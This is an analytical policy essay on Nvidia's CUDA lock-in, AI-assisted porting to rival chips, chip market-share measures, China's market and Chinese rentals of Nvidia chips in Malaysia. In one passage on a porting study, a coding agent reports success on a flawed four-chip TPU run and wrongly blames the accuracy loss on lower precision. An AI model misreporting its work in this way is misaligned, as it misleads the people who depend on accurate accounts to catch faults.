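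Microsoft dropped AMD after the MI300X chip of 2023 because of unreliable memory and poor software, then skipped the next two versions, according to *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, a SemiAnalysis report by Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026). Microsoft has since announced that it will deploy AMD's new MI455X. Shan and colleagues also warn against reading too much into Meta's orders. Most are for a version of the MI455X with half the computing silicon and half the memory stacks, which Meta's recommendation-system teams chose. The group that builds Meta's most advanced models has no interest in it.

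These moves show that customers can leave Nvidia's software, but not that they are leaving American suppliers, since Google, Amazon, AMD and Broadcom are all American. A move from Nvidia's CUDA to Amazon's Trainium is a loss for Nvidia's shareholders, but officials who want the world to use American technology have no reason to mind.

### Chinese developers and Ascend

Moving to Huawei's Ascend chips would take a buyer out of the American chip supply, but the best-known attempt to train a model on them went badly. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its planned R2 model on Ascend and could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers at its offices. DeepSeek went back to training on Nvidia chips and used Ascend only to run the model. CNAS described the same arrangement a month later.

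Huawei has had more success with its own models. In May 2025 its researchers reported training Pangu Ultra MoE, a language model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascend chips. The chips did useful work at 30% of their theoretical peak speed. Huawei had an advantage over DeepSeek because it made the chips and could design the model around them. In January 2026 Zhipu, a Beijing AI company, released GLM-Image, an image generator that it said it had trained entirely on Ascend. Training an image generator is less demanding than training a leading language model, but this is an example of a company outside Huawei training a model on the chips.

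CNAS argues that if American laboratories could reduce their reliance on Nvidia without political pressure, Chinese laboratories with strong national incentives can probably do the same. Beijing has used energy-efficiency rules and security warnings to discourage the use of some American chips. One weakness in the comparison is that the American laboratories moved to chips that were already good enough to train their best models, often with help from the chips' designers. Political pressure can make a Chinese laboratory accept a worse chip or a longer delay, but it doesn't ensure that a training run will succeed.

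Huawei is also investing in technology that would let CUDA code run on other chips, according to CNAS. Researchers have begun measuring whether AI can port such code. *CANN Bench* (2026), named after Huawei's counterpart to CUDA, compares the performance of kernels written by AI agents with the limits of Huawei's Ascend hardware.

### What AI agents can port

In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that one of its models, Mythos, had got Claude running on AMD chips in three days "with basically no human intervention". Mythos wrote or converted nearly all the kernels. Downing's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (2026) reports that similar work had previously taken up to 12 months. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Says Its AI Model Cut AMD Chip Switch to Three Days* (2026), Mythos brought one Claude model's prompt processing, the stage in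 which the model reads its input, to a useful speed on AMD's MI355X chip. Moving all of Claude's training and operations to AMD chips would be a much larger job.

In a broader test on smaller projects, Sun and colleagues asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move ten PyTorch research projects from an Nvidia L4 GPU to a Google TPU. Each project changed or fine-tuned an existing model, and the chosen experiment had to fit on one chip. The researchers then checked the agent's work themselves by comparing it with a run of the original code on the Nvidia chip.

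Eight of the ten projects still achieved their purpose after the move, and three of those trained faster and more cheaply than before. In the median project, the agent used $9.74 of computing for its own reasoning and took just under two hours. People had to step in an average of 2.4 times per project. Nine projects ran to the end, and their median run took 62% as long as on Nvidia's L4, though four were slower. The L4 is a modest chip, so these speeds are weak evidence about how Nvidia's best products would compare.

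The agent made 70 attempts, of which 53 failed, 26 of them without an error message. The most common cause was the TPU software repeatedly recompiling the program or waiting for the main processor, which could make training steps tens of times slower while everything appeared to work.

One extra experiment used four TPU chips instead of one. The program finished and the agent reported success, but accuracy had dropped from 86.53% to 84.89%. The original code combined the corrections from all 32 examples in a batch and then limited their size. The new version limited them separately on each chip before combining them, which changed how the model learned. When the researchers asked for an explanation, the agent attributed the drop to the TPU's lower-precision arithmetic, but the single-chip version used the same arithmetic and matched the GPU. A company that tested only on one chip would have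 missed the fault.

Better software can help as much as a better agent. In October 2026, Google and Meta released TorchTPU, a new way to run PyTorch on TPUs. With it, the agent moved a related experiment to TPUs without changing any original files, and training ran 1.86 times faster and cost 25% less than on Nvidia's L4.

Direct translation of CUDA kernels is harder to judge from these projects, because most of their code was ordinary PyTorch. *Kaizen* presents ChatPORT, a set of language models specially trained to convert scientific software. The best one produced correct code 79% of the time when translating CUDA into OpenMP, an open standard for parallel programs. Someone still has to check the translations to find the roughly one in five that are wrong.

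These results lower the switching cost, but by how much depends on the work that agents do not yet do reliably. Take the invented buyer of 1,000 chips from the previous section, which could save $3.5 million by switching but would pay $20 million for porting. Suppose $14 million of that is for writing code and $6 million for testing, tuning and repairs. If agents cut the first part by 99%, roughly the reduction in time that Anthropic achieved, and leave the second unchanged, the costs are:

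| | Engineers alone | With AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the code | $14 million | $0.14 million |
| Testing, tuning and repairs | $6 million | $6 million |
| Total | $20 million | $6.14 million |
| Smallest order that recovers the cost | about 5,700 chips | about 1,750 chips |

Many more buyers could now afford to leave, though this one still could not. If agents also halved the cost of testing, the total would fall to $3.14 million and the buyer would switch. Sun and colleagues found silent failures, which suggests that testing will be slower to automate than writing code.

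### Reasons the dependence may last

Nvidia's hardware keeps improving while customers port their software. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues found that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs at 16-bit arithmetic, a common format in AI, doubled every 1.43 years, which is about 62% growth a year. A rival chip that matched Nvidia's at the start of a year-long porting project could be well behind by the end, though a three-day project would avoid that problem. They also compared the best chips from Nvidia, AMD and Intel through 2025, and concluded that Nvidia's lead was shrinking, but too little to cause a major shift in the market.

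AMD's software has improved a great deal. SemiAnalysis once gave the company no chance of catching up with Nvidia, but in July 2026 Shan and colleagues gave it a "great chance of success" if it could fix the slow and difficult production of Helios, its first AI system to fill a whole rack, and give its engineers enough stable computers to test software on. AMD had less than a tenth of Nvidia's internal capacity for this testing. It missed its target of matching at least 90% of Nvidia's most important automated tests for vLLM, a popular program for running models, after managers moved computers away from the team responsible.

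AI agents make that shortage worse, because each agent needs chips to test its code on, and one engineer may direct dozens of agents. A data centre operator that wants agents to port its software to the rival's chips would first need access to some of those chips.

A company that moves to a rival may also have to port its code more than once. Shan and colleagues point out that AMD's MI455X uses a completely different instruction set from the MI355X, so it needs different kernels. Nvidia's new Rubin chips have instructions very similar to those of the previous generation. A company that wrote its own low-level code for AMD in 2025 would have to redo much of it for the next chip, which adds to the cost of leaving Nvidia after the first purchase. Companies that write only in PyTorch can leave most of that work to AMD.

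### From a large laboratory to a Malaysian operator

A large laboratory spends so much on computing that a small percentage saving can cover the cost of porting. Anthropic's computing bill was $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Saving 0.25% of that bill would cover the hypothetical $20 million porting project. According to The Next Web's industry sources, designing a new chip costs about $500 million, or less than 6% of the same bill.

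Chipmakers also pay their largest customers to switch. AMD's agreements with OpenAI and Meta include stock options. Shan and colleagues estimate that these could be worth close to 105% of what the two companies spend if they buy enough chips and AMD's share price reaches $600. The options are part of S, the subsidy in the switching condition, and could make switching worthwhile even where porting is expensive. A small operator in Johor is unlikely to get the same terms, so OpenAI's willingness to buy from AMD is poor evidence of what that operator would do.

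The shortage of engineers matters most where the operator would have to solve problems itself. The Sun, a Malaysian newspaper, quoted Woon Tai Hai of the National Tech Association of Malaysia on the effects of American chip restrictions. It reported that some Malaysian companies were exploring Ascend or falling back on older GPUs, but that compatibility issues and gaps in software support made the change difficult. It did not quantify the cost. Still, a company without kernel programmers would struggle to repeat what Anthropic did on Trainium, and DeepSeek's failure shows that even a skilled laboratory with the chipmaker's help can run into trouble.

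A Malaysian operator that serves open models could benefit from work like the faster software for Qwen3.5 on AMD chips, which did not require each user to employ kernel programmers. A small company could also use coding agents, at least for projects like those that Sun and colleagues tested. An operator could move one open-model service to a few rival chips, compare the results with those from its Nvidia system, and expand only if they matched. It could do the same for tenants that train their own models only if they gave it access to their code.

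It also matters to Washington which chips the operator moves to. A Malaysian company that left Nvidia for AMD would still be buying American chips, and the strongest evidence of successful porting comes from moves of that kind. A move to Huawei's Ascend chips would be riskier, but a company that removes CUDA-specific code to use AMD or Google chips has already done part of the work, because Huawei maintains an extension that connects PyTorch to Ascend.

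## What market-share figures show, and what happened in China

Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser, has summed up his view of AI policy as "Winning the AI race = market share." AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) quotes the line to dispute it. Market share is a reasonable measure of who is selling today, but it depends heavily on what one counts and cannot show whether buyers will stay. China is the closest thing to a test of whether they will, because Nvidia once had almost the whole market there and then lost it.

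### What to count

In an invented example, a country that already has 3,000 older American chips buys 1,000 new American chips at $35,000 each and 1,000 Chinese chips at $15,000 each. The new American chips are three times as fast as the Chinese ones. Chinese AI models produce three quarters of the output from the country's data centres.

| Measure | American share |
|---|---|
| Chips bought this year | 50% |
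| Money spent on chips this year | 70% |
| Computing power bought this year | 75% |
| Installed base, in chips | 80% |
| Output served by American models | 25% |

An official could use the fourth row to announce a victory, and a critic could use the last to announce a defeat.

Fortune's estimate that Nvidia has roughly 85% of the market covers only GPUs used to train the most capable models. It therefore excludes laboratories that switch to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, which are American but are not GPUs.

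Revenue depends on prices as well as quantities. Nvidia kept 74.8% of its revenue after production costs in the quarter to October 25, 2026 (Wraight, 2026, *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*). A competitor that sold its chips near cost would look much smaller by revenue than by computing power. The stock of chips already in use changes slowly, so a supplier that has stopped winning orders can look dominant by that measure for years.

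Axios reported that Krishnan suggested another measure, counting the tokens (fragments of words) that models process. This comes closest to what Washington wants to know, but Axios noted that it would be hard to do, especially for Chinese systems. Token counts also change quickly. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in November that weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had grown 35-fold in a year. She added that token prices had fallen by nearly 60% since May, according to a Chinese transcript in Eastmoney's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026). A cheap model with a few heavy users could therefore have a large share of tokens but a small share of revenue.

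A high share of the chip market need not lead to a high share of the model market. AI Frontiers reports that Chinese developers trained 100 of their 103 AI models in 2024, or 97%, on American hardware. In September 2025 Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most popular family of open models, and many of its users were Western companies with American chips.

The essay suggests that officials have drawn the wrong lesson from Huawei's success in 5G networks. A country that buys Huawei's 5G equipment must also use Huawei's software, whereas the owner of a GPU can run anyone's model. Dean Ball, the main author of President Trump's executive order on exporting the American AI stack, has acknowledged that the United States might subsidise data centres abroad and then find them running Chinese models. He proposes that American developers operate AI services in those data centres, but AI Frontiers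 found that most deals up to December 2025 were plain hardware sales.

### Malaysia's part of Nvidia's sales

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the October quarter, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres. It gave no separate figure for Malaysia in those results, so any comparison has to be an estimate.

Malaysia's electric power capacity can be used to estimate a rough ceiling on its share of Nvidia's sales. In a case described in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), about $2.5 billion of AI servers would have needed more than 100 MW, or roughly $25 million of servers per megawatt. Filling all of Malaysia's 1.4 GW with such servers would have cost about $35 billion. That is about 8% of the $424 billion or so in revenue that Nvidia expects this financial year, counting its forecast for the last quarter. The true share is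 probably much lower, because many Malaysian data centres do ordinary computing and operators bought their equipment over several years. Nvidia's newest systems may cost more per megawatt, which would raise the ceiling.

Individual customers also look small relative to Nvidia's total sales. Megaspeed, the Singapore-based cloud company under investigation, was one of Nvidia's biggest customers in Southeast Asia. Grunewald puts its purchases at $4.6 billion or more between 2023 and November 2025. At its latest pace, Nvidia sells that much to data centres in about four days.

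Estimates for the whole region are larger. The investment bank Jefferies expects the November 2026 rule on foreign data centres with Chinese customers to reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia's growth forecast implies total revenue of about $740 billion over roughly the same period, so the expected loss is 6% to 8% of revenue. Jefferies' estimate covers every country the rule affects and mainly measures Chinese demand. Critics quoted in the same article attribute up to 20% of Nvidia's revenue to customers linked to China.

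Malaysia matters to Nvidia but hardly affects its share of the world market. A stronger case for selling there would be that Malaysia is worth winning for its own sake, or that other countries will copy its choice of suppliers.

### If every chip already has a buyer

A sale to Malaysia raises Nvidia's total sales only if Nvidia has spare chips. Suppose Nvidia can make 100 chips, its rivals can make 20, and buyers want more than 120. Nvidia then has 83% of the world market. If it sends ten of its chips to Malaysia instead of Texas, its share in Malaysia rises, but its world share stays at 83%.

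The evidence from late 2026 mostly supports this objection. Kress said that Nvidia's computing power was fully in use at every large and specialist cloud company it supplied. Customers who renewed long-term rentals of Hopper chips, a generation from 2022, were paying up to twice the original price. Rents for the newer B300 had risen more than 60% since its launch. Rents for old equipment usually rise only when new equipment is scarce.

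Kress told investors that orders already waiting for newer chips would keep the new export rule from reducing Nvidia's overall revenue. *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang's Return* (EconoTimes, December 1, 2026) reported that she stood by the growth forecast and said demand still exceeded supply. Nvidia has an interest in reassuring shareholders, but if Kress is right, the company can lose tens of billions of dollars of business in Southeast Asia and sell the same chips to other buyers, as the supply objection predicts.

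It is less clear which part of the supply chain sets the limit. On Nvidia's earnings call a year earlier, executives mentioned power, financing, memory and chip factories, according to a summary by VectorShift. By November 2026 Nvidia had raised its growth forecast from 70% to 75%, partly because suppliers could provide more. It was signing up more makers of substrates (the base on which a chip sits) and of advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory. Its purchase commitments had reached $390 billion, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). This suggests that parts still limit sales, but it doesn't show that memory is the scarcest.

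Wraight reports that Nvidia's inventories grew from $21.4 billion in January to $39.7 billion in October. This growth is compatible with a shortage, because a manufacturer that expects to ship 12% more next quarter needs more parts and half-built systems.

A lack of buildings or electricity can also limit sales. Kress said that Nvidia charges everyone the same price and allocates chips partly by whether a customer has its site and money ready. An American customer still waiting for a power connection loses nothing for now if a chip goes to Johor. But the sale would add to Nvidia's total only if no other customer with a finished site wanted the chip, and in late 2026 there was usually another customer who did.

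AI Frontiers adds that American AI companies have been short of chips and compete with foreign buyers for them. If a chip sent to Malaysia would otherwise have gone to an American AI company, the export could reduce the United States' share of the model market without increasing its share of the chip market.

The best reply is that shortages end and customers remember whom they bought from. In the example above, suppose buyers want 150 chips a few years later and every supplier can meet its orders. Nvidia might sell 130 of them (87%) if the early sale persuaded Malaysia to order its next ten chips from Nvidia, but 120 (80%) if Malaysia had started with a rival and stayed with it. The Texan buyer who had to wait would buy from Nvidia in either case.

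That reply assumes that Malaysia had a real chance to start with the rival, but AI Frontiers reported in December 2025 that Huawei was not yet exporting AI chips. It also assumes that the early sale affects the later one, which is the lock-in claim itself. So early placement is a reason to favour Malaysia over Texas only for someone who already believes that customers become locked in.

### Nvidia's sales in China

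Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, said in May 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. That October he said it was zero. He was lobbying against export controls, so he had reason to stress the loss, but Nvidia's accounts confirm the downward trend.

In April 2025 Washington restricted the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China to stay within earlier limits. It began granting licences in July, and in August the Trump administration announced that Nvidia could sell to approved buyers if it gave the government 15% of the proceeds. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia had booked no H20 revenue from China that quarter and was still waiting for a regulation to implement the arrangement.

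By then the Chinese government was also an obstacle to sales. In September 2025 Axios reported that it had told China's big technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips. Two months later Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter. VectorShift's summary attributes the missing orders to geopolitics and stronger competition in China, a market that Huang valued at about $50 billion a year.

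In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, the most powerful chip of the Hopper generation. The United States formally eased its licensing policy in January and approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The chips had to pass through the United States, which charged a 25% tariff on them.

Few H200 chips reached China. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 in August. By then Beijing was approving imports case by case. Grunewald estimated in November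 that about 40,000 H200s had entered the mainland since Trump's decision, less than a third of the number of Nvidia chips that Megaspeed alone had bought.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the October quarter, about 2% of its revenue. On November 17 Kress said that the company was no longer shipping them and had no current plans to resume, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She gave no reason. Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter includes no sales of data-centre processors to China.

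The same article repeats a Reuters report that around 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved imports on a large scale. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because even at $20,000 each, the chips would be worth $12 billion, five times the quarter's licensed sales. Nvidia may have recorded some of the sales in other periods or under other countries, or the estimate may be too high.

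Sales inside China are also a poor measure of what Chinese companies use. Grunewald estimates that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed into China. Nvidia's chips still provide a large share of the computing behind Chinese models, even though the company's share of legal sales on the mainland has fallen close to zero.

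### The "addiction" argument

In 2025 supporters of chip sales to China made the lock-in argument, saying that the sales would keep Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack." Just Security's commentary *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* explains that if this were true, each extra dollar China invested in AI would tend to strengthen the American industry instead of Huawei and its partners. It argues that the effect would be temporary and calls Nvidia's chips "less of an addiction than a gateway drug," since Chinese developers could run more and more of their own software on American hardware and bring in Chinese chips as these improved.

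The events of 2026 count against both sides to some extent. Chinese developers stayed with Nvidia and kept renting its chips abroad. In late October a Chinese seller was quoting about three times the previous year's price for an eight-chip H200 server, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). Nobody confirmed a sale at that price, but the increase suggests that customers still wanted the chips. The commentary predicted that Chinese laboratories could leave Nvidia, but most of the leading ones have not yet done so.

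However, the developers' attachment did not bring Nvidia many orders. Engineers and their employers bore the switching costs, while the government decided what could enter the country. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher quoted by Technopolis News, says Beijing would rather create demand for Chinese chips than go on relying on better ones from Nvidia. The government could accept the delay to AI companies to support its chipmakers, whereas the addiction argument treats China as a single customer that weighs its own switching costs.

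### Who drove the customers away?

These events may show that even a 95% market share gives a supplier little protection when a government wants to stop buying from it. Beijing's 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, already aimed to replace imported chips. When Washington reopened the market to the H20 and then to the much better H200, Beijing turned away most of these chips.

The other reading is that American controls are to blame. According to Tom's Hardware's *White House crypto and AI adviser warns China catching up*, Huang warned in 2025 that if American companies stayed out of China, Huawei would supply both China and "everybody else". David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, used China as a warning in a narrower argument about countries like Malaysia. He agreed that the best American chips should not go to China, but feared that strict limits on other countries would make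 them turn to Huawei. Officials would then ask why they had not used their early lead to "lock it in".

The second reading better explains the timing of Nvidia's decline. In 2021, six years after Beijing announced its plan, Nvidia still had 95% of the market by Huang's count. Its share fell to 50% while the United States was banning one chip after another, so some of those customers did not choose to leave. The American controls also gave Chinese chipmakers a market where the best foreign products were illegal.

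It explains the period after July 2025 less well, because Nvidia then had permission to sell and Beijing was the main obstacle. American policy still had some influence. Within five months Washington had restricted the H20, begun to license it and said it would take a cut of the sales. The H200 was already a generation behind Nvidia's best chip. The Just Security commentary, which rejects the addiction argument, accepts that the controls damaged Chinese companies' trust in American suppliers. Nobody can know whether Beijing would have turned the chips away if Washington had never restricted them.

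The two periods together suggest that Beijing's wish to stop relying on American chips was not enough until American controls added pressure, and that lifting some of the controls did not bring the customers back. A seller that hopes to keep a country through lock-in would have to worry about both.

### How far China's case applies to Malaysia

The first reading applies only weakly to Malaysia, which has no maker of data-centre AI chips to protect. When Beijing turns away an H200, it can hope that the order will go to Huawei and pay for a better Chinese chip. If Malaysia did the same, it would only exchange one foreign supplier for another, and its data centres would bear the cost. Its government might still want a second supplier for safety or a better price.

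Malaysia also lacks China's large AI laboratories, which can adapt their models to a new chip and share the results. But it could switch from American suppliers without building its own chip industry, by importing chips from another country if that country had enough to sell.

The second reading is more relevant, because American rules can push Malaysian buyers away from American suppliers whatever their government wants. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer quoted by Technopolis News, expects the November 2026 rule to make some data centres outside China either certify that they serve no Chinese customers or look to rival chipmakers. Malaysia still faces much milder restrictions than China, since its operators can keep buying Nvidia's best chips if they meet the conditions.

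Beijing can affect Nvidia's sales in Malaysia too. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that ByteDance and the other approved buyers had American licences for up to 100,000 H200s each, but most of those chips had to stay outside the mainland. Such restrictions encourage Chinese companies to do their Nvidia computing abroad, and some rent it in Malaysia. If Huawei could one day meet their needs, Beijing might tell them to bring the work home. Malaysian data centres would then lose tenants and Nvidia would lose orders, even though no one in Malaysia had decided to switch suppliers.

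## Who uses the chips in Malaysia, and which models they run

In Malaysia, the company that buys AI chips often neither houses nor uses them. Many of the users are Chinese companies working on Chinese models. This weakens the lock-in argument, which depends on people in Malaysia building up code and skills on American chips, and on American models being adopted along with the hardware.

### How a Chinese company rents American chips

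The usual arrangement is a lease on a data centre that a non-Chinese company owns and operates, according to The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a reprint of a Financial Times report. In outline, it works like this:

1. A cloud company with no Chinese parent orders servers containing Nvidia chips.
2. It installs them in its own data centre, or in space rented from a landlord who supplies the building, power and cooling.
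3. A Chinese company leases the servers, sometimes through a subsidiary in Singapore or Malaysia.
4. The Chinese company's engineers load their code and data, train or run a model, and take the results home.

*Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, the Malaysian arm of Megaspeed, operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor owned by YTL. Outside investors can also help pay for the chips. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025, Wall Street Journal) describes a fund that signed up customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia, then bought hundreds of Nvidia servers to lease to them from Malaysia. One investor, who put in $5 million, recalled the fund's advice to "move fast before the rules tighten up". He was betting on a few profitable years rather than making a lasting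 commitment to American technology.

Renting in this way was generally legal before November 2026 because US rules mostly controlled where a chip went and who received it. The chip stayed in Malaysia, its buyer had no Chinese parent, and the Chinese tenant received only computing time. The seller would have needed a licence to sell the same chip to the tenant's own Malaysian subsidiary.

Thea Kendler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under President Biden, told Huang and Lin that officials had always worried about remote access. The worldwide rule of January 2025 would have required foreign buyers to accept conditions on how they used the chips, possibly including a bar on Chinese users. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025, but warned American companies to take steps to prevent customers from training Chinese AI models on their chips. Because several companies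 stood between Nvidia and the final user, it was often unclear whether anyone had ignored the warning. Existing providers now have until February to obtain a licence to keep offering remote access, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia asks partners to hold server shipments to Southeast Asia* (2026).

### What is known about the tenants

The most quoted estimate, that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 GW of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market, comes from unnamed people in the industry, and the government has no register of end users to check it against. The estimate also covers all kinds of computing. Industry sources told Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, that Malaysian data centres also host social media and e-commerce services, which need far fewer AI chips. If the estimate is right, Chinese AI use is at most 700 MW and could be much lower.

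A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project gave Mustaffa a similar estimate for future capacity. He said operators may have reserved large amounts of electricity in advance, half of it for Chinese clients, and that up to half of the capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen" under the new American rules. His account adds only a little support, because he too was unnamed and people in the same industry tend to repeat each other's numbers.

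In November 2025, two people with direct knowledge told the Financial Times that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres. They said such training had increased steadily since the US government restricted the H20 that April. Neither company commented. Both also use data centres in the region to serve customers outside China, so some of the chips they rent there are for work they would not otherwise do in China.

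In March 2026 Tanna and Christy of Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, to install about 500 Nvidia systems with some 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia. The hardware would probably cost more than $2.5 billion. At the rough ratio of $25 million of servers per megawatt from the previous section, the hardware would need about 100 MW, or a seventh of the capacity that supposedly serves the Chinese market.

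These were plans, and the journalists' sources were unnamed, but the companies' replies make the plans somewhat more credible. Nvidia said the export rules allow such clouds "by design" and that it reviews every cloud partner before supplying it. Aolani said it followed the rules and aimed to serve several companies. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* reported that BIS accepted the arrangement, "at least for now". Aolani owned only about $100 million of hardware at the time. It could hardly have planned an order 25 times that size without expecting a very large customer, so ByteDance's preferences probably mattered more than Aolani's in the choice of Nvidia.

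### The engineers with the hard drives

Huang and Lin's account of one smaller tenant shows that a rental can leave little behind. In early March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. Together the drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video for training a model. Sending that data over the internet could have taken months. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre.

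The engineers had spent more than eight weeks in China preparing the data and adjusting the training program, because large changes would be difficult once they had left. They later took several hundred gigabytes of results back to China, including the new model's parameters, and the data centre received rent.

The company first rented through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Nvidia and its vendors began checking end users more strictly, the data centre asked the company to rent through a Malaysian one instead, hoping to attract less scrutiny. A corporate registry document shows that the new company had three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent. The document is firm evidence for these details, but the account of the journey comes from people involved.

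Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken domestic law. It added that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods in Malaysia at the time and that data centres were free to make their own commercial decisions, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

### Nvidia's 49% limit, and the American tenants

In late 2026 Nvidia reportedly began requiring cloud companies to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*). Five people told the Financial Times that Nvidia's sales staff communicated the requirement verbally and that it applied only to new contracts. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it. Teoh reported the limit as an existing requirement and added that Nvidia asks its cloud partners for some information about their customers.

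A limit on new contracts changes the mix of tenants slowly. Suppose a cloud company already rents 20,000 chips to Chinese customers and buys 20,000 more. If the limit covers only the new chips, Chinese customers could rent 9,800 of them (49%), which would give them 29,800 of the 40,000, or about 75%. The limit would most affect a company that wanted to build a new data centre for a single Chinese tenant.

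American companies are the other large group of users. Lee (2026) reports in *CSPs expand Malaysia AI server hubs as Southeast Asia grows* that Microsoft and Google are leading the next expansion of AI computing capacity in Malaysia. Both would use American chips wherever they built data centres, so sales to them are poor evidence that anyone in Malaysia has become attached to American hardware. Their Malaysian customers might, however, become attached to their cloud services.

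### When a Chinese tenant depends on Nvidia

Any dependence on Nvidia that comes from renting chips in Johor falls mainly on tenants such as ByteDance, whose engineers write the CUDA code. Companies such as YTL depend on their tenants. Teoh reported that YTL's power company lost an eighth of its market value, or RM5.5 billion, in the week from November 10, 2026, as investors tried to work out how much of its business came from Megaspeed. One analyst wondered whether YTL could find replacement customers.

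Nvidia argues that the United States gains from this. It told Reuters that winning the business of foreign clouds would bring home "tens of billions of dollars and high paying jobs", and it told Huang and Lin that running the world's cloud services on American infrastructure helps the United States set global AI standards. Another argument is strategic: Chinese engineers who can rent Nvidia chips have less reason to improve Huawei's. The Irish Times reports that DeepSeek, which trains its models in China on Nvidia chips it bought before the export bans, is also helping Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers develop their next generation. Washington can also order a cloud company in Malaysia to stop serving Chinese customers, but it can't stop them from using a chip that is already in China.

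Renting chips to Chinese companies in Malaysia could also hurt the United States. Nvidia cannot legally sell Blackwell chips such as the B200 in China, but a Chinese company could rent tens of thousands of them in Malaysia and use them to improve models that compete with American ones. By late 2025, Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao were among the best-performing language models in the world. Chinese tenants can also displace American ones. Huang and Lin report that a Beijing technology company took over a lease on 200 AI servers that a Malaysian data centre had first set aside for an American cloud company.

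Chinese developers don't depend entirely on American chips. Most prefer Nvidia chips for training, but they increasingly use Chinese chips to run finished models, which accounts for a growing share of all AI computing. Chinese law also bars companies from sending private data abroad, so a developer that wants to adapt a model to a Chinese client's records has to do it in China. Even a company that trains every new model in Malaysia therefore has reason to make its software work on Huawei's chips.

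Revenue is the weakest part of Nvidia's case while other customers are waiting for the same chips, because Nvidia would earn about as much by selling to them. The strategic part depends on what a developer renting chips in Malaysia would do if it couldn't. A developer that could train an equally good model on Huawei chips gains little from renting, so Washington would lose little by allowing it, but that developer could also easily leave Nvidia. A developer with no good substitute depends heavily on Nvidia and gains a great deal from renting, so the harm to Washington increases along with the benefit.

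The weeks of preparation and the suitcases of hard drives suggest that in 2025 at least some tenants had no good substitute for the chips they rented. For an official who mainly wants to slow Chinese AI, the rentals therefore do more harm than good. An official who mainly wants to keep Chinese developers away from Huawei could reasonably accept them, though the developers' attachment to Nvidia did not stop Beijing from blocking the company's sales in China. Neither official would gain much leverage over Malaysia from the rentals.

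### Why AI chips are not like 5G equipment

American officials often have Huawei's 5G networks in mind when they talk about exporting AI. AI Frontiers quotes Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, saying that countries passed over Western alternatives to Huawei because the United States could not put together "the packages necessary to export it out". He may well be right about what wins customers, since many governments would rather buy a complete, financed system than assemble one.

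An AI package may not keep its customers the way a 5G network does, because Huawei's equipment requires Huawei's software, while an Nvidia server can run anyone's model. Its owner could switch from Meta's Llama to Alibaba's Qwen within a day, without permission from Nvidia or the US government.

CUDA, which runs only on Nvidia's hardware, is more like Huawei's 5G software than the models are. The comparison is therefore reasonable for the lower layers of the AI stack but not for the models, the layer officials hope will spread American influence.

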